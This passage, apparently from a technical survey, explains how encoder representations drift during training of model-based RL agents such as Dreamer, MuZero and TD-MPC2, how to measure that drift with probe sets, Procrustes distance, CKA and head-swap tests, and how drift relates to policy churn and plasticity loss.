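The last term, c‖θ‖², penalizes large parameters, including the encoder's. Its gradient is 2cθ, so in plain gradient descent it shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each update. The encoder can therefore change even when all the predictions are correct. In a converged network, the prediction losses offset this shrinkage on average, but not necessarily for observations that no longer appear in the training data.

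Vakalis found that a single value target brings few task variables into the latent state, so a design without reconstruction may leave many of them out. MuZero's policy target may help, since a separate probability for each action can carry more information than one number. However, Vakalis did not test MuZero, and the size of this benefit is unknown.

On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's objective with Q-learning, which trains a single head to estimate action values, and removed the search. The resulting agent learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. They suspect that search provides a stronger learning signal than Q-learning's targets. The comparison changed the loss, the heads and the search together, so it does not isolate the policy gradient's effect on the encoder.

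### TD-MPC2

TD-MPC2 also works without a decoder, but it keeps the policy loss away from the encoder. An update takes a short recorded sequence, encodes its first observation and predicts the following latent states from the recorded actions. Hansen and colleagues train the encoder, dynamics, reward head and value heads jointly on three errors at each step:

‖z′ₜ − sg(h(s′ₜ))‖² + CE(r̂ₜ, rₜ) + CE(q̂ₜ, qₜ)

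The first is the consistency loss, the squared distance between the predicted latent state z′ₜ and h(s′ₜ), the encoder's output for the actual next observation. The other two are cross-entropies (CE), which measure the errors in the predicted reward and value. A factor λᵗ, with λ at most 1, gives later steps less weight.

In this calculation, the encoder produces both the starting state and the targets of the consistency loss. Gradients from all three losses reach its parameters through the starting state, but a stop-gradient blocks them through the targets. Without that stop-gradient, training could reduce the loss by moving the targets towards the predictions. Even with it, the consistency loss would be zero if the encoder gave every observation the same latent state and the dynamics learned to predict that state. The reward and value losses discourage this outcome, because identical latent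 states cannot yield different predictions.

The consistency loss also does not keep the encoder close to its earlier versions. Its targets come from the current encoder, so the encoder and the dynamics can change together while the loss stays low. TD-MPC2 limits these changes by dividing the latent state into groups and forcing the numbers in each group to be positive and add up to 1. This rules out most rotations, but two numbers in a group can still swap what they represent. If the third and fifth numbers swapped, a frozen head that relied on the third would receive what used to be the fifth. Hansen and colleagues found the normalization essential for stable training, but this does not imply that each feature keeps its position.

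The value target is

qₜ = rₜ + γ Q̄(z′ₜ, p(z′ₜ)),

where p is the policy head and Q̄ an exponential moving average of the value head. TD-MPC2 has five value heads, each with an averaged copy, and takes the lower estimate from two copies chosen at random. No averaged encoder accompanies them, so these older heads read latent states from the current model.

The policy head has its own loss, which is lower when the policy favors actions with a high Q and keeps some randomness in choosing them. The gradient passes through the value heads to measure how changing the action would change Q, but Hansen and colleagues use it to update only the policy head, so this loss doesn't update the value heads or the encoder. The policy still affects the encoder indirectly, because its action p(z′ₜ) appears in the value target.

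Under this arrangement, the policy head depends on features it cannot influence. The planner partly limits the effect of a poor policy head, since that head supplies only a fraction of the candidate action sequences and the planner samples the rest. But the planner scores all of them with the reward and value heads, so it cannot correct for errors in those heads. The encoder also changes often, as TD-MPC2 by default makes one update per environment step.

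### Policy gradients in a shared network

An older experiment gives a reason for TD-MPC2's treatment of the policy. In *Reinforcement Learning with World Model*, Liu, Gu and Liu (2020) built an agent whose recurrent network supplied features to a model head, a value head and a policy head. The model head predicted the next state, and the policy head learned to choose actions with a high estimated value. They tested six combinations of losses for updating the shared recurrent network, only on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task.

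The policies became nearly random in all three combinations that included the policy loss. Of the others, the model and value losses together performed best, ahead of either loss alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policy loss was too strong for the shared network, and warn of feedback loops between policy and value when both depend on the same features.

One such loop could arise from a policy loss that rewards high values. This loss can fall because the policy head chooses a better action, or because the encoder changes the latent state so that the value head's output rises. If the robot is at the far end of the building, the encoder could give the corridor there a latent state similar to that of the area around the desk, which would raise the estimated value without the robot moving. The value loss would counteract this, but only on the observations in its batch. Liu and colleagues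 did not examine the features, so their experiment does not establish that this happened.

Policy gradients can be safe in a shared encoder, as they are in MuZero. MuZero's policy loss measures the distance to recorded action probabilities, and that distance would usually increase if the encoder represented every corridor as the desk. The type of policy loss seems to matter more than whether policy gradients reach the encoder. The HalfCheetah experiment does not settle this, because it covered one task and only switched losses on or off, without trying smaller weights.

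### Encoders that no head can move

Stop-gradients can also separate the encoder from every head. Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, did this in agents without a world model. Their method, Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), trains the encoder to match each image with one from slightly later in the same episode. It shifts both images by a few random pixels, passes the later one through a slowly averaged copy of the encoder, and computes a matching score lᵢⱼ between image i and the later image of pair j. The loss for image i is

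−log(exp(lᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lᵢⱼ)),

which is small when the image matches its own partner better than the other later images in the batch. Rewards and actions play no part in it.

The resulting agents did about as well as agents with ordinary joint training, or better, on all six control tasks and in the 3D environments that Stooke and colleagues tested. On Atari they matched the jointly trained agents in five of eight games but did worse in the other three, most clearly in Breakout and Space Invaders. In those three games, letting the reinforcement learning losses shape the encoder alongside ATC, or using ATC only to initialize it, gave better results than joint training without ATC. The encoder evidently learned something useful from the heads' losses in those games that it did not learn from image matching.

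A maze task shows how a detached encoder can miss features that matter for reward. The goal object rarely came into view, and the detached agent scored slightly below the jointly trained one when its encoder learned from uniformly sampled images. When Stooke and colleagues sampled moments before large rewards more often, the detached agent scored higher than the jointly trained one. No reward gradient reached the detached encoder in either case, so rewards influenced it only through the choice of training images.

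The encoder keeps changing during training even when the heads are detached from it. In most of the control tasks, the ATC encoder received one update per policy update, so the heads had to fit changing features that their own losses did not affect. Stooke and colleagues also pretrained encoders on demonstrations and then froze them. In the four control tasks used for that comparison, frozen ATC encoders matched or outperformed joint training.

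### The heads of the three agents compared

The entries for Dreamer describe the 2025 version. "Averaged copy" refers to an exponential moving average of the head's parameters.

| Agent | Head | Labels | Does its loss move the encoder? | Averaged copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Reward predictor | Recorded rewards | Yes | No |
| Dreamer | Critic, on imagined rollouts | Predicted rewards and the critic's own values | No | Yes, to steady the critic's outputs |
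| Dreamer | Critic, on replayed sequences | Recorded rewards and imagined returns | Probably, by default; depends on the code | Same copy as above |
| Dreamer | Actor | No correct actions; learns from estimated returns | No | No |
| MuZero | Reward | Recorded rewards | Yes | No |
| MuZero | Value | Final result in board games; rewards plus a search value in Atari | Yes | No |
| MuZero | Policy | Action probabilities from the search | Yes | No |
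| TD-MPC2 | Reward | Recorded rewards | Yes | No |
| TD-MPC2 | Terminal value (five Q-functions) | Recorded reward plus a value from the averaged copies | Yes | Yes, one for each Q-function |
| TD-MPC2 | Policy prior | No correct actions; learns from the Q-functions | No | No |

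## Measuring how far the representation has drifted

A low loss does not show that an encoder has stayed still, because a head that trains along with it can keep its own error small while the latent states change. To measure drift, one has to run the same observations through an older and a newer version of the encoder and compare the results. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a fixed set of recorded observations, the probe set, and keep it unchanged throughout training.
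2. Save the encoder, the dynamics and all the heads at regular intervals. Each saved version is a checkpoint.
3. Encode the whole probe set with every checkpoint, and store the latent states and the heads' outputs.
4. Compare each checkpoint, observation by observation, with the previous one and with a fixed early one.

Comparing with an early checkpoint matters because small changes add up. If the delivery robot's encoder rotates its latent states by one degree between checkpoints, neighbouring checkpoints look almost identical, but a head saved 90 checkpoints ago reads a different feature. *Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models* (2026) reports this effect in an encoder used for image generation. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, neighbouring checkpoints stayed above 0.95 from step 30,000 onward, but similarity to the initial encoder had fallen to 0.46 by step 50,000.

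### Choosing and encoding the probe set

Every checkpoint must process the same stored observations, because if each one controls the robot, their actions soon differ and they receive different images. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares checkpoints of robot policies that learned tasks in sequence, avoids this by replaying one checkpoint's trajectories to all of them.

For an agent with memory, each probe is a sequence of images and actions that leads up to the moment of interest. Each checkpoint has to process the sequence from its start, because starting from an older checkpoint's memory vector would mix two versions of the network. Kapturowski and colleagues measured the errors that such stale recurrent states cause.

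A similarity score computed on a finite sample holds only for that sample, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out. The robot's probe set should therefore include rare situations, failed deliveries, and cases that separate features that usually occur together, such as a fully charged robot far from the desk.

Drift measurements should also cover imagined latent states, since a planner passes these to the heads. Each checkpoint can generate them by encoding the start of a recorded sequence and using its own dynamics to predict the rest from the recorded actions. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) found a large gap between reward predictions on encoded and imagined states in a Dreamer-style model of a lunar lander. The true reward for a crash was −100. The reward head predicted about −80 when the encoder had processed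 the crash, but only −7 to −10 when the model imagined the same crash from 25 steps earlier. Drift did not cause this gap, because the head and encoder came from the same checkpoint, but a test on encoded observations alone would have missed most of the error.

### Distances and similarity scores

Let zᵢ and zᵢ′ be the latent states that the old and new encoders assign to probe i, out of n probes. The simplest measure is the raw displacement, the root-mean-square distance between the two:

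D = √((1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ′ − zᵢ‖²)

The distance between latent states responds to every kind of change, including rotations, but it doesn't account for which features the heads use. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for planning towards goals, compares two versions of its dynamics model. One learned to predict latent states that yield the right value, and the other learned to match the encoder's outputs. Over 16-step rollouts, the first version's latent states were further from the encoder's, but its value errors were smaller.

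The displacement also depends on the arbitrary scale of each feature. Smolyanskiy and Shock found this problem with a different measure, the share of the reward head's gradient that lies in directions the next observations can reveal. They ranked twelve training runs by this share before and after whitening, which rescales the latent states so that they vary equally in all directions. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.09. Raw displacements are therefore hard to compare between agents, and even within one agent it helps to divide them by the spread of the old latent states. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) instead uses the cosine similarity between the two encodings of each example, but this ignores changes in length, which can also change a head's output.

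The Procrustes distance is what remains after the best possible rotation or reflection. Let Z and Z′ be matrices with one row per probe, from which one has subtracted the average row. Then

P = min_Q ‖ZQ − Z′‖_F / √n,

where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The best Q is UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of ZᵀZ′. A large D with a small P means that the encoder has mostly rotated, reflected or shifted its latent states. Those are changes that refitting can undo, but they can ruin a fixed head.

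Centred kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether probes that were similar to each other under the old encoder are still similar under the new one. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) gives the formula for its linear version, with the same centred matrices:

CKA(Z, Z′) = ‖ZᵀZ′‖²_F / (‖ZᵀZ‖_F · ‖Z′ᵀZ′‖_F)

The CKA score runs from 0 to 1. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes that rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling either matrix leaves the score unchanged. Subtracting the average also makes CKA ignore any constant shift of the latent states, even though a shift changes the output of a fixed head. Other invertible changes lower the score, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) observes, so CKA can fall even when a refitted head would recover completely. *Contravariance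 Theory* shows that a high linear CKA implies a high similarity on a scaled version of the Procrustes measure, so a high Procrustes similarity adds little reassurance when CKA is already high.

### A rotation that CKA does not register

The robot's latent state is (g, b), where g is nearness to the goal and b is battery charge, and the reward head outputs g. The probe set has four observations: (0.9, 0.2), (0.1, 0.8), (0.9, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.2). The table gives the measures for three changes to the encoder. The third change sets g to zero in an encoder that already produces (g, 5b). The last column gives the average error of the best possible new head.

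| Change to the encoder | Raw displacement | Procrustes distance | CKA | Average change in old head's output | Error after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90° | 1.22 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Battery feature stretched fivefold | 2.33 | 1.20 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearness erased | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.997 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

As in the earlier example, the rotation makes the head output battery charge instead of nearness. Yet the numerator and denominator of CKA are both 0.64² + 0.36², or 0.539, before and after the rotation, so the score is exactly 1. The Procrustes distance is 0.

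Stretching the battery feature lowers CKA to 0.55 but does not harm the head. Erasing nearness removes the only feature the reward depends on, yet CKA is still 0.997 because battery charge accounts for nearly all the variation in the latent states. A similarity score alone therefore cannot establish whether a head still works.

Changes that resemble rotations also occur in trained networks. Si and Qin applied CKA to their continually trained networks and found that much of the drift moved individual vectors but approximately preserved the similarities between probe samples. CKA can miss a large part of the drift in such networks. The earliest stage was an exception, with a CKA of about 0.64 even between adjacent checkpoints.

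### The head-swap test

The head-swap test measures the effect on the head directly. It runs the old head h on the latent states from both encoders and averages the difference:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |h(zᵢ′) − h(zᵢ)|

The fifth column of the table gives this measure. For a policy head, one can instead count the probes on which the preferred action changes. The same head runs with both encoders, so the difference can't come from further training of the head or a change of policy. The test therefore works for value heads too. To include imagined latent states, one swaps the dynamics model together with the encoder, since each dynamics model has learned to predict forward from its own encoder's latent states. Combining encoders and heads from separate training runs is harder, because their features never matched.

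A small S means that the encoder update barely changed the head's outputs on these probes. The outputs may still be wrong if the head was already inaccurate. A large S means that a frozen copy of the head would now give different outputs, but the agent's current head may have adjusted in the meantime. Checking this requires comparing the current head's outputs with recorded rewards or, for a value head, with the returns of one fixed policy.

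### Controls for noise, chance and lost information

Dreamer samples part of its latent state, so encoding the same observation twice with the same checkpoint gives two different vectors. Without a control, this noise looks like drift. One can estimate it by encoding the probe set twice with each checkpoint. If N and N′ are the average squared distances between repeated encodings under the old and new checkpoints, the expected noise in D² is (N + N′)/2. For example, if D is 0.5 and repeated encodings differ by 0.3 under the old checkpoint and 0.4 under the new one, the expected noise is (0.09 + 0.16)/2 = 0.125, half of the measured D² of 0.25. The head-swap test also needs a noise baseline, which is the difference between the old head's outputs on two encodings of the same observation from the old checkpoint. Nijjer avoided the problem by using the most probable latent state instead of a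 sample.

CKA has a different baseline, because even randomly paired latent states do not score zero. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), a study of agents trained on video games, gives the expected score after shuffling the rows of one matrix:

√(PR · PR′) / (n − 1)

The participation ratio (PR) is roughly the number of directions over which the latent states spread. If both encoders have a PR of 20, the chance CKA score is 0.2 with 101 probes and 0.02 with 1,001. In one game, one type of encoder had a raw score 3.44 times that of another, but only 1.14 times as high after each score was divided by its chance level. CKA also requires row i of both matrices to come from the same input. The study therefore rejects comparisons between training and held-out observations, even though these comparisons produce scores well above chance.

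A third control distinguishes information that the new encoder represents differently from information it has lost. One fits a new head to the new encoder's latent states and recorded rewards, then tests it on probes left out of the fitting. Leaving probes out is essential because the lunar lander model has a latent state of 272 numbers, so a linear head could usually match any 200 rewards exactly, even if the latent states contained no information about them. If labels depend on the agent's behaviour, one also has to recompute them at each checkpoint. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did both for small networks that read an agent's plans from its internal activity, collecting new data and training new networks every million steps over the first 50 million.

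Refitting and the head-swap test together narrow down the cause of an error. The table assumes that the old head was accurate with the old encoder and that all three heads run on the new encoder's latent states.

| Old head | Current head | Refitted head | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | Any drift did no harm on these probes |
| Wrong | Accurate | Accurate | The current head followed the drift, but a frozen head would be stale |
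| Wrong | Wrong | Accurate | The current head is stale, and refitting repairs it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The encoder has lost information, or the refitted head is too simple |
| Accurate | Wrong | Accurate | The head's own training made it worse |

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) gives an example of lost information in MPAIL2, a robot agent that learns its reward from demonstrations. When the reward and value losses also trained the agent's encoder, as they do in TD-MPC2, the latent states collapsed in four of five runs. During the collapse, the learned reward could not separate the demonstrations from the robot's own data, and the agent's total successes fell by more than half.

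### Measurements in model-based agents

Few researchers have measured drift between checkpoints of a model-based agent. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists representation drift during training as an open challenge that makes imagined data less consistent.

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained small MuZero agents on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, and MountainCar, where it drives an underpowered car up a hill. For MountainCar they used a latent state of only four numbers and plotted it in three dimensions at several points in training, using the directions of greatest variation as axes. At first, nearly all observations had the same latent state. The latent states then spread out to fill the available space, with states of similar value close together. A head saved early in training would probably have been useless by the end, but de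 Vries and colleagues did not test old heads or compute a distance between checkpoints. Plots are a poor substitute for these measurements because axes chosen separately for each checkpoint can hide a rotation or create the appearance of one.

Their main finding was that a single trained agent produced two different latent paths for the same successful run. They got one path by encoding every observation, and the other by encoding only the first observation and letting the dynamics predict the later latent states from the same actions. The two paths diverged, and the predicted one seemed to occupy a completely different region of the latent space. MuZero has no loss that keeps them together. A probe set made only of encoded observations would therefore miss many of the latent states that MuZero's heads receive during search.

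De Vries and colleagues tried two additional losses that brought the paths closer together. One pulled the predicted latent states towards the encoded ones, much like TD-MPC2's later consistency loss, and the other reconstructed observations from the predictions. Neither loss helped on CartPole. On MountainCar, both sped up learning but did not change final performance. The mismatch thus slowed learning on one task but did not prevent the heads from supporting a good policy.

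Nijjer's 2026 experiments come closest to a head-swap test in a Dreamer agent. Nijjer compared the final checkpoint of each four-task run with checkpoints from the earlier phases. As described above, the agent lost its action preferences while the reward head kept working. Nijjer had predicted that the reward head would forget selectively, and the data refuted this. The continuation head also detected episode ends at every checkpoint, with scores of 0.95 to 1.0. This pattern fits the second row of the diagnostic table, where the current head tracks drift that would make a frozen head stale.

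The evidence is limited to three runs per experiment on small gridworlds. Nijjer's main measure for the reward head is a difference between two averages, so a constant added to all the head's outputs would cancel out. In a separate check, the head predicted no false rewards on failed episodes, which is partial evidence against such a shift.

There seems to be no comparable test for TD-MPC2. *Recovered or Memorized?* (2026) examines the model's latent states on a simulated pendulum and finds that their predictions follow the simulator under some conditions, most consistently over ten steps. This result is some evidence of what the latent states contain, but it doesn't show whether an old head could still read them after further training.

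Smolyanskiy and Shock looked for measurements that could predict when planning would fail. They saved 100 checkpoints from a run on a fixed set of human demonstrations and used each one to plan landings. The average return, smoothed over neighbouring checkpoints, peaked at 153 and collapsed after epoch 380, while the loss on held-out data kept falling. They then screened 108 summaries of offline measurements across 17 runs. None predicted the collapse better than expected by chance, and the best candidate failed on 12 new runs. They did not establish whether drift contributed to the collapses, but their result is a reason not to rely on probe measurements alone. They recommend running the planner a small number of times in the real environment.

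### Tracking features with a fixed dictionary

Distances and head-swap tests show that the representation has changed, but not which features changed. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked individual features in a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, during reinforcement learning. Qwen is not a model-based agent and has no world model or value head of the kind discussed here, but their method could apply to any saved latent states.

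Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each internal state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. They pooled internal states from 13 checkpoints, covering 600 training steps, and trained a single dictionary of 12,288 features on them. With a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, feature 12 in one would have no relation to feature 12 in another. They then froze the dictionary and used it to describe every checkpoint's states, with 32 active features per state.

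The Jaccard overlap between the active features and those of the original model fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716. This is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set. For example, two sets of 32 features that share 27 have an overlap of 27/37, or 0.73. About ten features accounted for most of the change in average activation, and the ones that strengthened responded mainly to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas.

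Unlike CKA, a fixed dictionary can reveal a rotation, because the rotated states activate different entries. However, in Du and colleagues' experiment the dictionary left 52% to 54% of the variation in the states unexplained, and a head could depend on that part. The unexplained share barely changed, which suggests that a worsening dictionary fit did not cause the fall in overlap. Training the shared dictionary also requires states from all the checkpoints, so the method is retrospective. Someone monitoring an agent during training would have to fit the dictionary to early checkpoints and watch whether the unexplained share grows.

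## Recognising drift in the agent's behaviour

Drift in the latent states changes what the agent does only if it changes which action comes out ahead. Suppose that a linear value head scores action a as Q(a) = wₐ·z, and that a is the best action and b the second best. A displacement Δz of the latent state reverses their order when

(w_b − wₐ)·Δz > Q(a) − Q(b).

The right-hand side is the action gap. A displacement that raises both values equally leaves the choice unchanged, even though both values are now wrong. At the delivery robot's fork, where the two corridors are worth 8.1 and about 6.6, only a relative change of more than 1.5 sends the robot the wrong way. But if the robot later has to pass a table, where going left is worth 7.30 and going right 7.25, an update that lowers the left value by 0.04 and raises the right value by 0.03 would flip the choice.

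### The loop through the data

A single flip of this kind lowers the robot's return by 0.05, but the data the robot collects afterwards can do more damage. If the robot now always passes the table on the right, the replay buffer fills with images from that side, and later encoder updates fit mainly those images. The robot collects no new experience on the left, so new errors in the value of going left can persist.

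*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (Sandhu and Parr, 2026) reports such a loop in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a model-free method that limits how far each update moves the action probabilities. The agent learned to reach a goal in a small grid of four rooms. Its critic overestimated the value of two rarely visited areas, and the policy there deteriorated. Further updates steered the agent away from those areas, so it never gathered the data that would have corrected the critic. Around iteration 80, the agent lost much of what it had learned. A second version kept the evaluated policy fixed while another policy collected data, and switched policies only once the value estimates had settled. This version found the optimal policy. Sandhu and Parr did not measure encoder drift, so their experiment shows how the loop sustains an error but not whether drift can cause one.

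They also prove a bound that shows which errors matter:

change in return ≥ (A − ε)/(1 − γ).

A is the average gain that the value estimates predict for the new policy, and ε is the average error of those estimates, both taken over the states and actions that the new policy will visit. If A is 0.05, ε is 0.08 and γ is 0.9, the return could fall by as much as 0.3. Because ε is averaged over the new policy's states, a value head can be accurate on all the old policy's states and still cause a harmful change. A probe set therefore needs some episodes from the newest policy.

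### How planning and imagined rollouts enlarge an error

If the reward head is wrong by at most δ at each of H imagined steps and the value head by at most δᵥ at the end, a planner's score for an action sequence can be wrong by

δ(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) + γᴴδᵥ.

With γ = 0.997 and 16 steps, the first term is 15.6δ. The imagined latent states can also move away from the correct ones. If the dynamics model magnifies a displacement by 10% per step, an initial displacement of 0.05 grows to 0.23 after 16 steps. If each step also adds a new error of 0.05, the total can reach about 2.0.

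These are worst cases, because errors of opposite sign partly cancel. The planner weakens that cancellation by choosing the sequence with the highest score. If all candidate sequences have the same true return and their errors average zero, the chosen sequence has a positive error. That error tends to grow with the number of candidates.

A bootstrapped value head can extend a reward error far beyond the planning horizon. Suppose an encoder update makes the reward head output 0.05 instead of 0 in one corner of the building. Sixteen steps there add only 0.78 to a plan's score, while a delivery is worth up to 10. But a value head that learns from imagined rollouts will move towards 0.05/(1 − 0.997), or 16.7, for staying in the corner forever. The robot would then stay there until training on the zero rewards it recorded corrected the reward head.

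Burchi and Timofte describe how MuZero's policy head learns to reproduce how often the search tried each action, so a planning error also affects the policy head.

### Policy churn

An agent's greedy action, the one with the highest Q-value, changes during training far more often than most practitioners expect. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured this in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, using DoubleDQN and the recurrent agent R2D2. Both agents normally take the greedy action, and neither has a world model. When the target network was exactly one update behind the current network, the researchers ran both networks on batches from the replay buffer and counted the states in which their greedy actions differed.

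Across 15 Atari games with three runs each, a single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. DoubleDQN makes about ten million updates, so the greedy action in an average state changes roughly a million times. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

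Much of this churn does not improve the policy. In Pong, about 5% of greedy actions still changed per update after the score had levelled off. In Catch, a toy game with known optimal values, late changes occurred mostly where several actions were equally good. A learning rule that widens action gaps also reduced churn. The number of flips on a probe set is therefore a poor alarm by itself. The sum of the action gaps that the flips crossed, calculated with the values from before the update, is more informative. A flip at the table then counts for 0.05 and one at the fork for about 1.5.

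Churn can even help, because an agent whose preferences keep changing tries more actions. DoubleDQN normally takes a random action 1% of the time. When Schaul and colleagues removed this randomness after the first 2% of training, the agent still did well in many games. They also tried removing most of the churn from its behaviour by having it act with the target network, which changes only every 120,000 frames. This sometimes lowered the score even when the agent still took random actions. When they removed the random actions as well, performance collapsed in most games.

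The agent kept most of this exploration with only a small part of its churn, when its actions came from a separate network copied from the trained one about every 1,000 updates. R2D2 relied more on random actions, and without them its exploration seemed to suffer in half the games. Anyone who slows an encoder's changes to protect its heads should still check that the agent keeps trying new actions.

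Schaul and colleagues suggest that model-based agents may have less churn because planning could smooth out some errors, but they did not test this. In a preliminary experiment with an agent that has a separate policy head, churn was about as high as in the other two agents.

### How much churn comes from the features

To find the source of churn, Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN for 50 million frames, then froze all but its last one to four layers and continued training. Churn increased with the number of trainable layers, and by far the largest increase came from going from one trainable layer to more than one. With one trainable layer, the agent had a linear head on fixed features, so most churn depends on changes in the features that enter the last layer.

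Those features are not the same as the encoder's output. DoubleDQN's image encoder has three convolutional layers, followed by a hidden layer of 512 units and the output layer. With the encoder frozen and the last two layers trainable, churn was still well above the linear case. If those two layers count as the head, much of the churn arises inside the head. Dreamer's critic has three layers, so freezing its encoder may leave considerable churn too. The experiment does not give a fixed percentage for each part, because freezing one part also changes how the rest learns.

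Two further experiments ruled out other sources of churn. It stayed high when a fixed policy supplied all the data, and also when the targets were actual returns instead of bootstrapped estimates. Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn results mainly from noisy updates to a deep network, where each update can affect every state.

To trace an agent's drift to its encoder or its head, one can run each combination of old and new encoder and head on the probe set and count the actions that flip relative to the old pair. If, out of 100 probes, the new encoder with the old head flips 12 actions, the old encoder with the new head flips 11, and the new pair flips only 4, the head has largely compensated for the encoder's change. If the new encoder alone flips 1 action and the new head alone flips 9, the drift comes mainly from the head's own training.

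### How value churn and policy churn feed each other

Tang and Berseth distinguish value churn, which affects a value network's outputs, from policy churn, which affects a policy network's outputs. When an agent has both networks, value churn alters which actions the policy learns to prefer, and policy churn alters which action's value enters the bootstrapped target. Churn in each network therefore biases the other network's next update, a cycle Tang and Berseth call the chain effect. TD-MPC2 has both links, because its policy head learns from Q and its value target uses the policy head's action.

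Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch from the replay buffer and penalizes changes in the network's output on it since the previous update:

L = L_train + λ · mean[(Qₜ(s, a) − Qₜ₋₁(s, a))²].

A similar term can stabilise the policy. On simulated robots, reducing policy churn often improved two standard agents with separate policy and value networks, while reducing value churn helped only slightly. Tang and Berseth suspect that the target network already reduces value churn. PPO benefited more when its networks were four times as wide. On the Ant task, CHAIN raised its mean return from about 3,010 to 4,920 over six runs.

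These gains are compatible with churn's value for exploration, because the agents in Schaul and colleagues' experiments needed only a little churn. Tang and Berseth also tested CHAIN on fixed datasets, where an agent does not explore. One of the methods, IQL, trains its value networks without using the policy, so it has no chain effect. Reducing either kind of churn still raised its mean score on five of six maze tasks, though several gains were smaller than the standard errors. Churn can therefore do harm without the chain effect, and the experiments do not show how much the chain effect adds.

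Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, that churn grew as agents gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks. They attribute this to the gradients for different observations becoming more alike, so that an update for one observation changes the outputs for many others. An extension of CHAIN outperformed related methods in most of 24 environments. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* limits churn by mixing a fixed pathway with a trainable one in each layer of the network. It uses "representational drift" as another name for churn, although either can occur without the other.

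### Testing whether drift caused a fall in return

When the return drops suddenly, the first step is to run an older saved agent, with its own encoder, dynamics model and heads, in the current environment. If it now does badly too, the task or the environment has changed. If it still does well, something in the training since then caused the drop.

The next test is to train two copies of the failing agent on the same data for the same number of updates. One copy trains in full, while the other trains only its heads, with the encoder and dynamics model frozen. If only the copy with the frozen encoder recovers, its heads had probably been lagging behind the encoder. Freezing also removes some churn, which could itself explain the recovery, so a head-swap test on checkpoints from before and after the drop is needed to confirm the result.

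A failure to recover does not rule out drift, because the encoder may have lost information or the head's training signal may be too weak, as it was for the actor in Nijjer's experiments.

### Unseen actions and changed data

A value head can be wrong about actions that are missing from its data even if the encoder has never changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that an agent trained on another system's logs can attach unrealistic values to such actions. A typical sign is that predicted values are far above the returns the agent then collects, mainly for rare actions. The direct test is to take those actions in the environment, or in a simulator if they could be dangerous, and compare the returns with the predictions. If an old head makes the same error with the encoder it was trained on, the error can occur without drift.

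The survey describes a notification system that was first trained on its predecessor's logs and then retrained daily on the results of its own decisions. In live comparisons, it performed as well as its predecessor at first and improved as it collected more of its own data. The new data may have corrected wrong value estimates for actions missing from those logs, but it could also have helped in other ways.

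A change in the agent's own data can cause a similar fall. The robot may have moved to a part of the building where its heads have had little training. One can check this by measuring the current reward head's error separately on episodes from before and after the fall. If the error appears only on the new episodes, that suggests the data is the cause, while errors on both suggest a problem in the encoder or the head. A second check is to restart from a checkpoint saved before the fall and let a fixed older policy collect all further data. If the agent's return then stays high, the change in data was probably part of the cause.

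### Loss of the ability to learn

Plasticity loss makes a network less able to update its predictions in response to new information. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the causes of unstable training. A head that has lost plasticity does not improve even on fixed inputs and targets, whereas a lagging head improves once its inputs stop changing. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traced the problem in two value-based agents to inactive units. After many task changes, only a tiny fraction of the units produced nonzero output.

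The suspect network has lost plasticity if it ends with a much larger error than a newly initialized one after both train on the same inputs and the same arbitrary targets for the same number of updates. Trying a remedy is a less reliable test, because a remedy can fail even when the network has lost plasticity. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) found that several established remedies failed in agents that learn only from fresh data, and that some did worse than no remedy.

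Unstable bootstrapping can look much like plasticity loss. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to the observations and actions in three simulated control tasks. In the hardest settings, unstable value learning became the main cause of failure, ahead of gradual plasticity loss. To tell the two apart, one can train a copy of the value head on recorded returns from a fixed policy. If the copy learns to predict those returns well, the head can still learn, and the bootstrapped targets are more likely to be the problem.

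### Collapsed features

*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) studied a more drastic failure in PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. It measured feature rank, the number of directions that account for 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer. The policy network's rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of eight robot configurations. The return also collapsed in three games and three robot tasks. More training on each batch of data made the collapse happen sooner.

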